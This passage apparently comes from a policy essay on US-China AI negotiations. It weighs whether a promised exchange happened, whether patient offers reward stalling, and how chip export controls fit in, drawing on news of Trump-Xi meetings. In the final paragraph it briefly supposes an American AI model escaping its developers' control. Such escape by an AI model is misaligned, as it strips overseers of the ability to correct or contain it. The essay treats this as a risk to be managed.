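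The two governments kept their promise of an exchange if the presidents' conversation or Rubio's technical contacts count as one. If the exchange had to be a meeting of delegations with an agenda, they probably missed it, or met without telling anyone. The published agreement doesn't settle which meaning applies. We could infer little about China from even a clear miss, since the US had promised the same exchange. An agreed date, place and list of participants would have made it easy to tell whether the promise was kept. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne, and the two governments could publish those details then.

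### Does patience reward delay?

Sceptics can object that the more carefully Washington designs its offers, the more time it gives a government that wants to stall. Such a government could take the full four months before each realistic reply date, then ask for clarification and get another four. Under a generous strategy, Washington would then forgive the delay and begin again. AI improves quickly in the meantime. If China is about eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, an 18-week wait is about half the American lead.

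Washington did not hold back while it waited in 2026, contrary to what the objection assumes. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Trump and Xi still met three days later, and Xi called for coordination on AI safety. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wanted US labs to keep their lead and, in the same interview, praised the agreement on human control of military AI. Washington can also protect its own networks whatever Beijing says. Brown reports that Bessent had said on "The Axios Show" in October that the United States needed to worry more about "resilience and defense".

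An open offer therefore does the US little harm as long as the US doesn't suspend anything important in return for mere talks. Washington should probably make clear in the offer that it won't, so that a later chip rule doesn't look like a broken promise. The rule may still make Chinese officials more distrustful, and any silence that follows would be harder to interpret. Analysts would prefer that the Commerce Department not act in the same week as the offer, but the department has other things to consider.

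Protective measures answer only part of the objection. Export controls can preserve a lead over China, but they can't stop an American model from escaping its developers' control, and that danger keeps growing in both countries during a slow negotiation. If the danger is near, four months is a long time to wait for a reply, and the proposer might sensibly trade some clarity for a faster answer. It could ask for a temporary measure within two weeks and, if China doesn't respond, let the offer lapse and change its plans without treating the silence as proof of bad faith.
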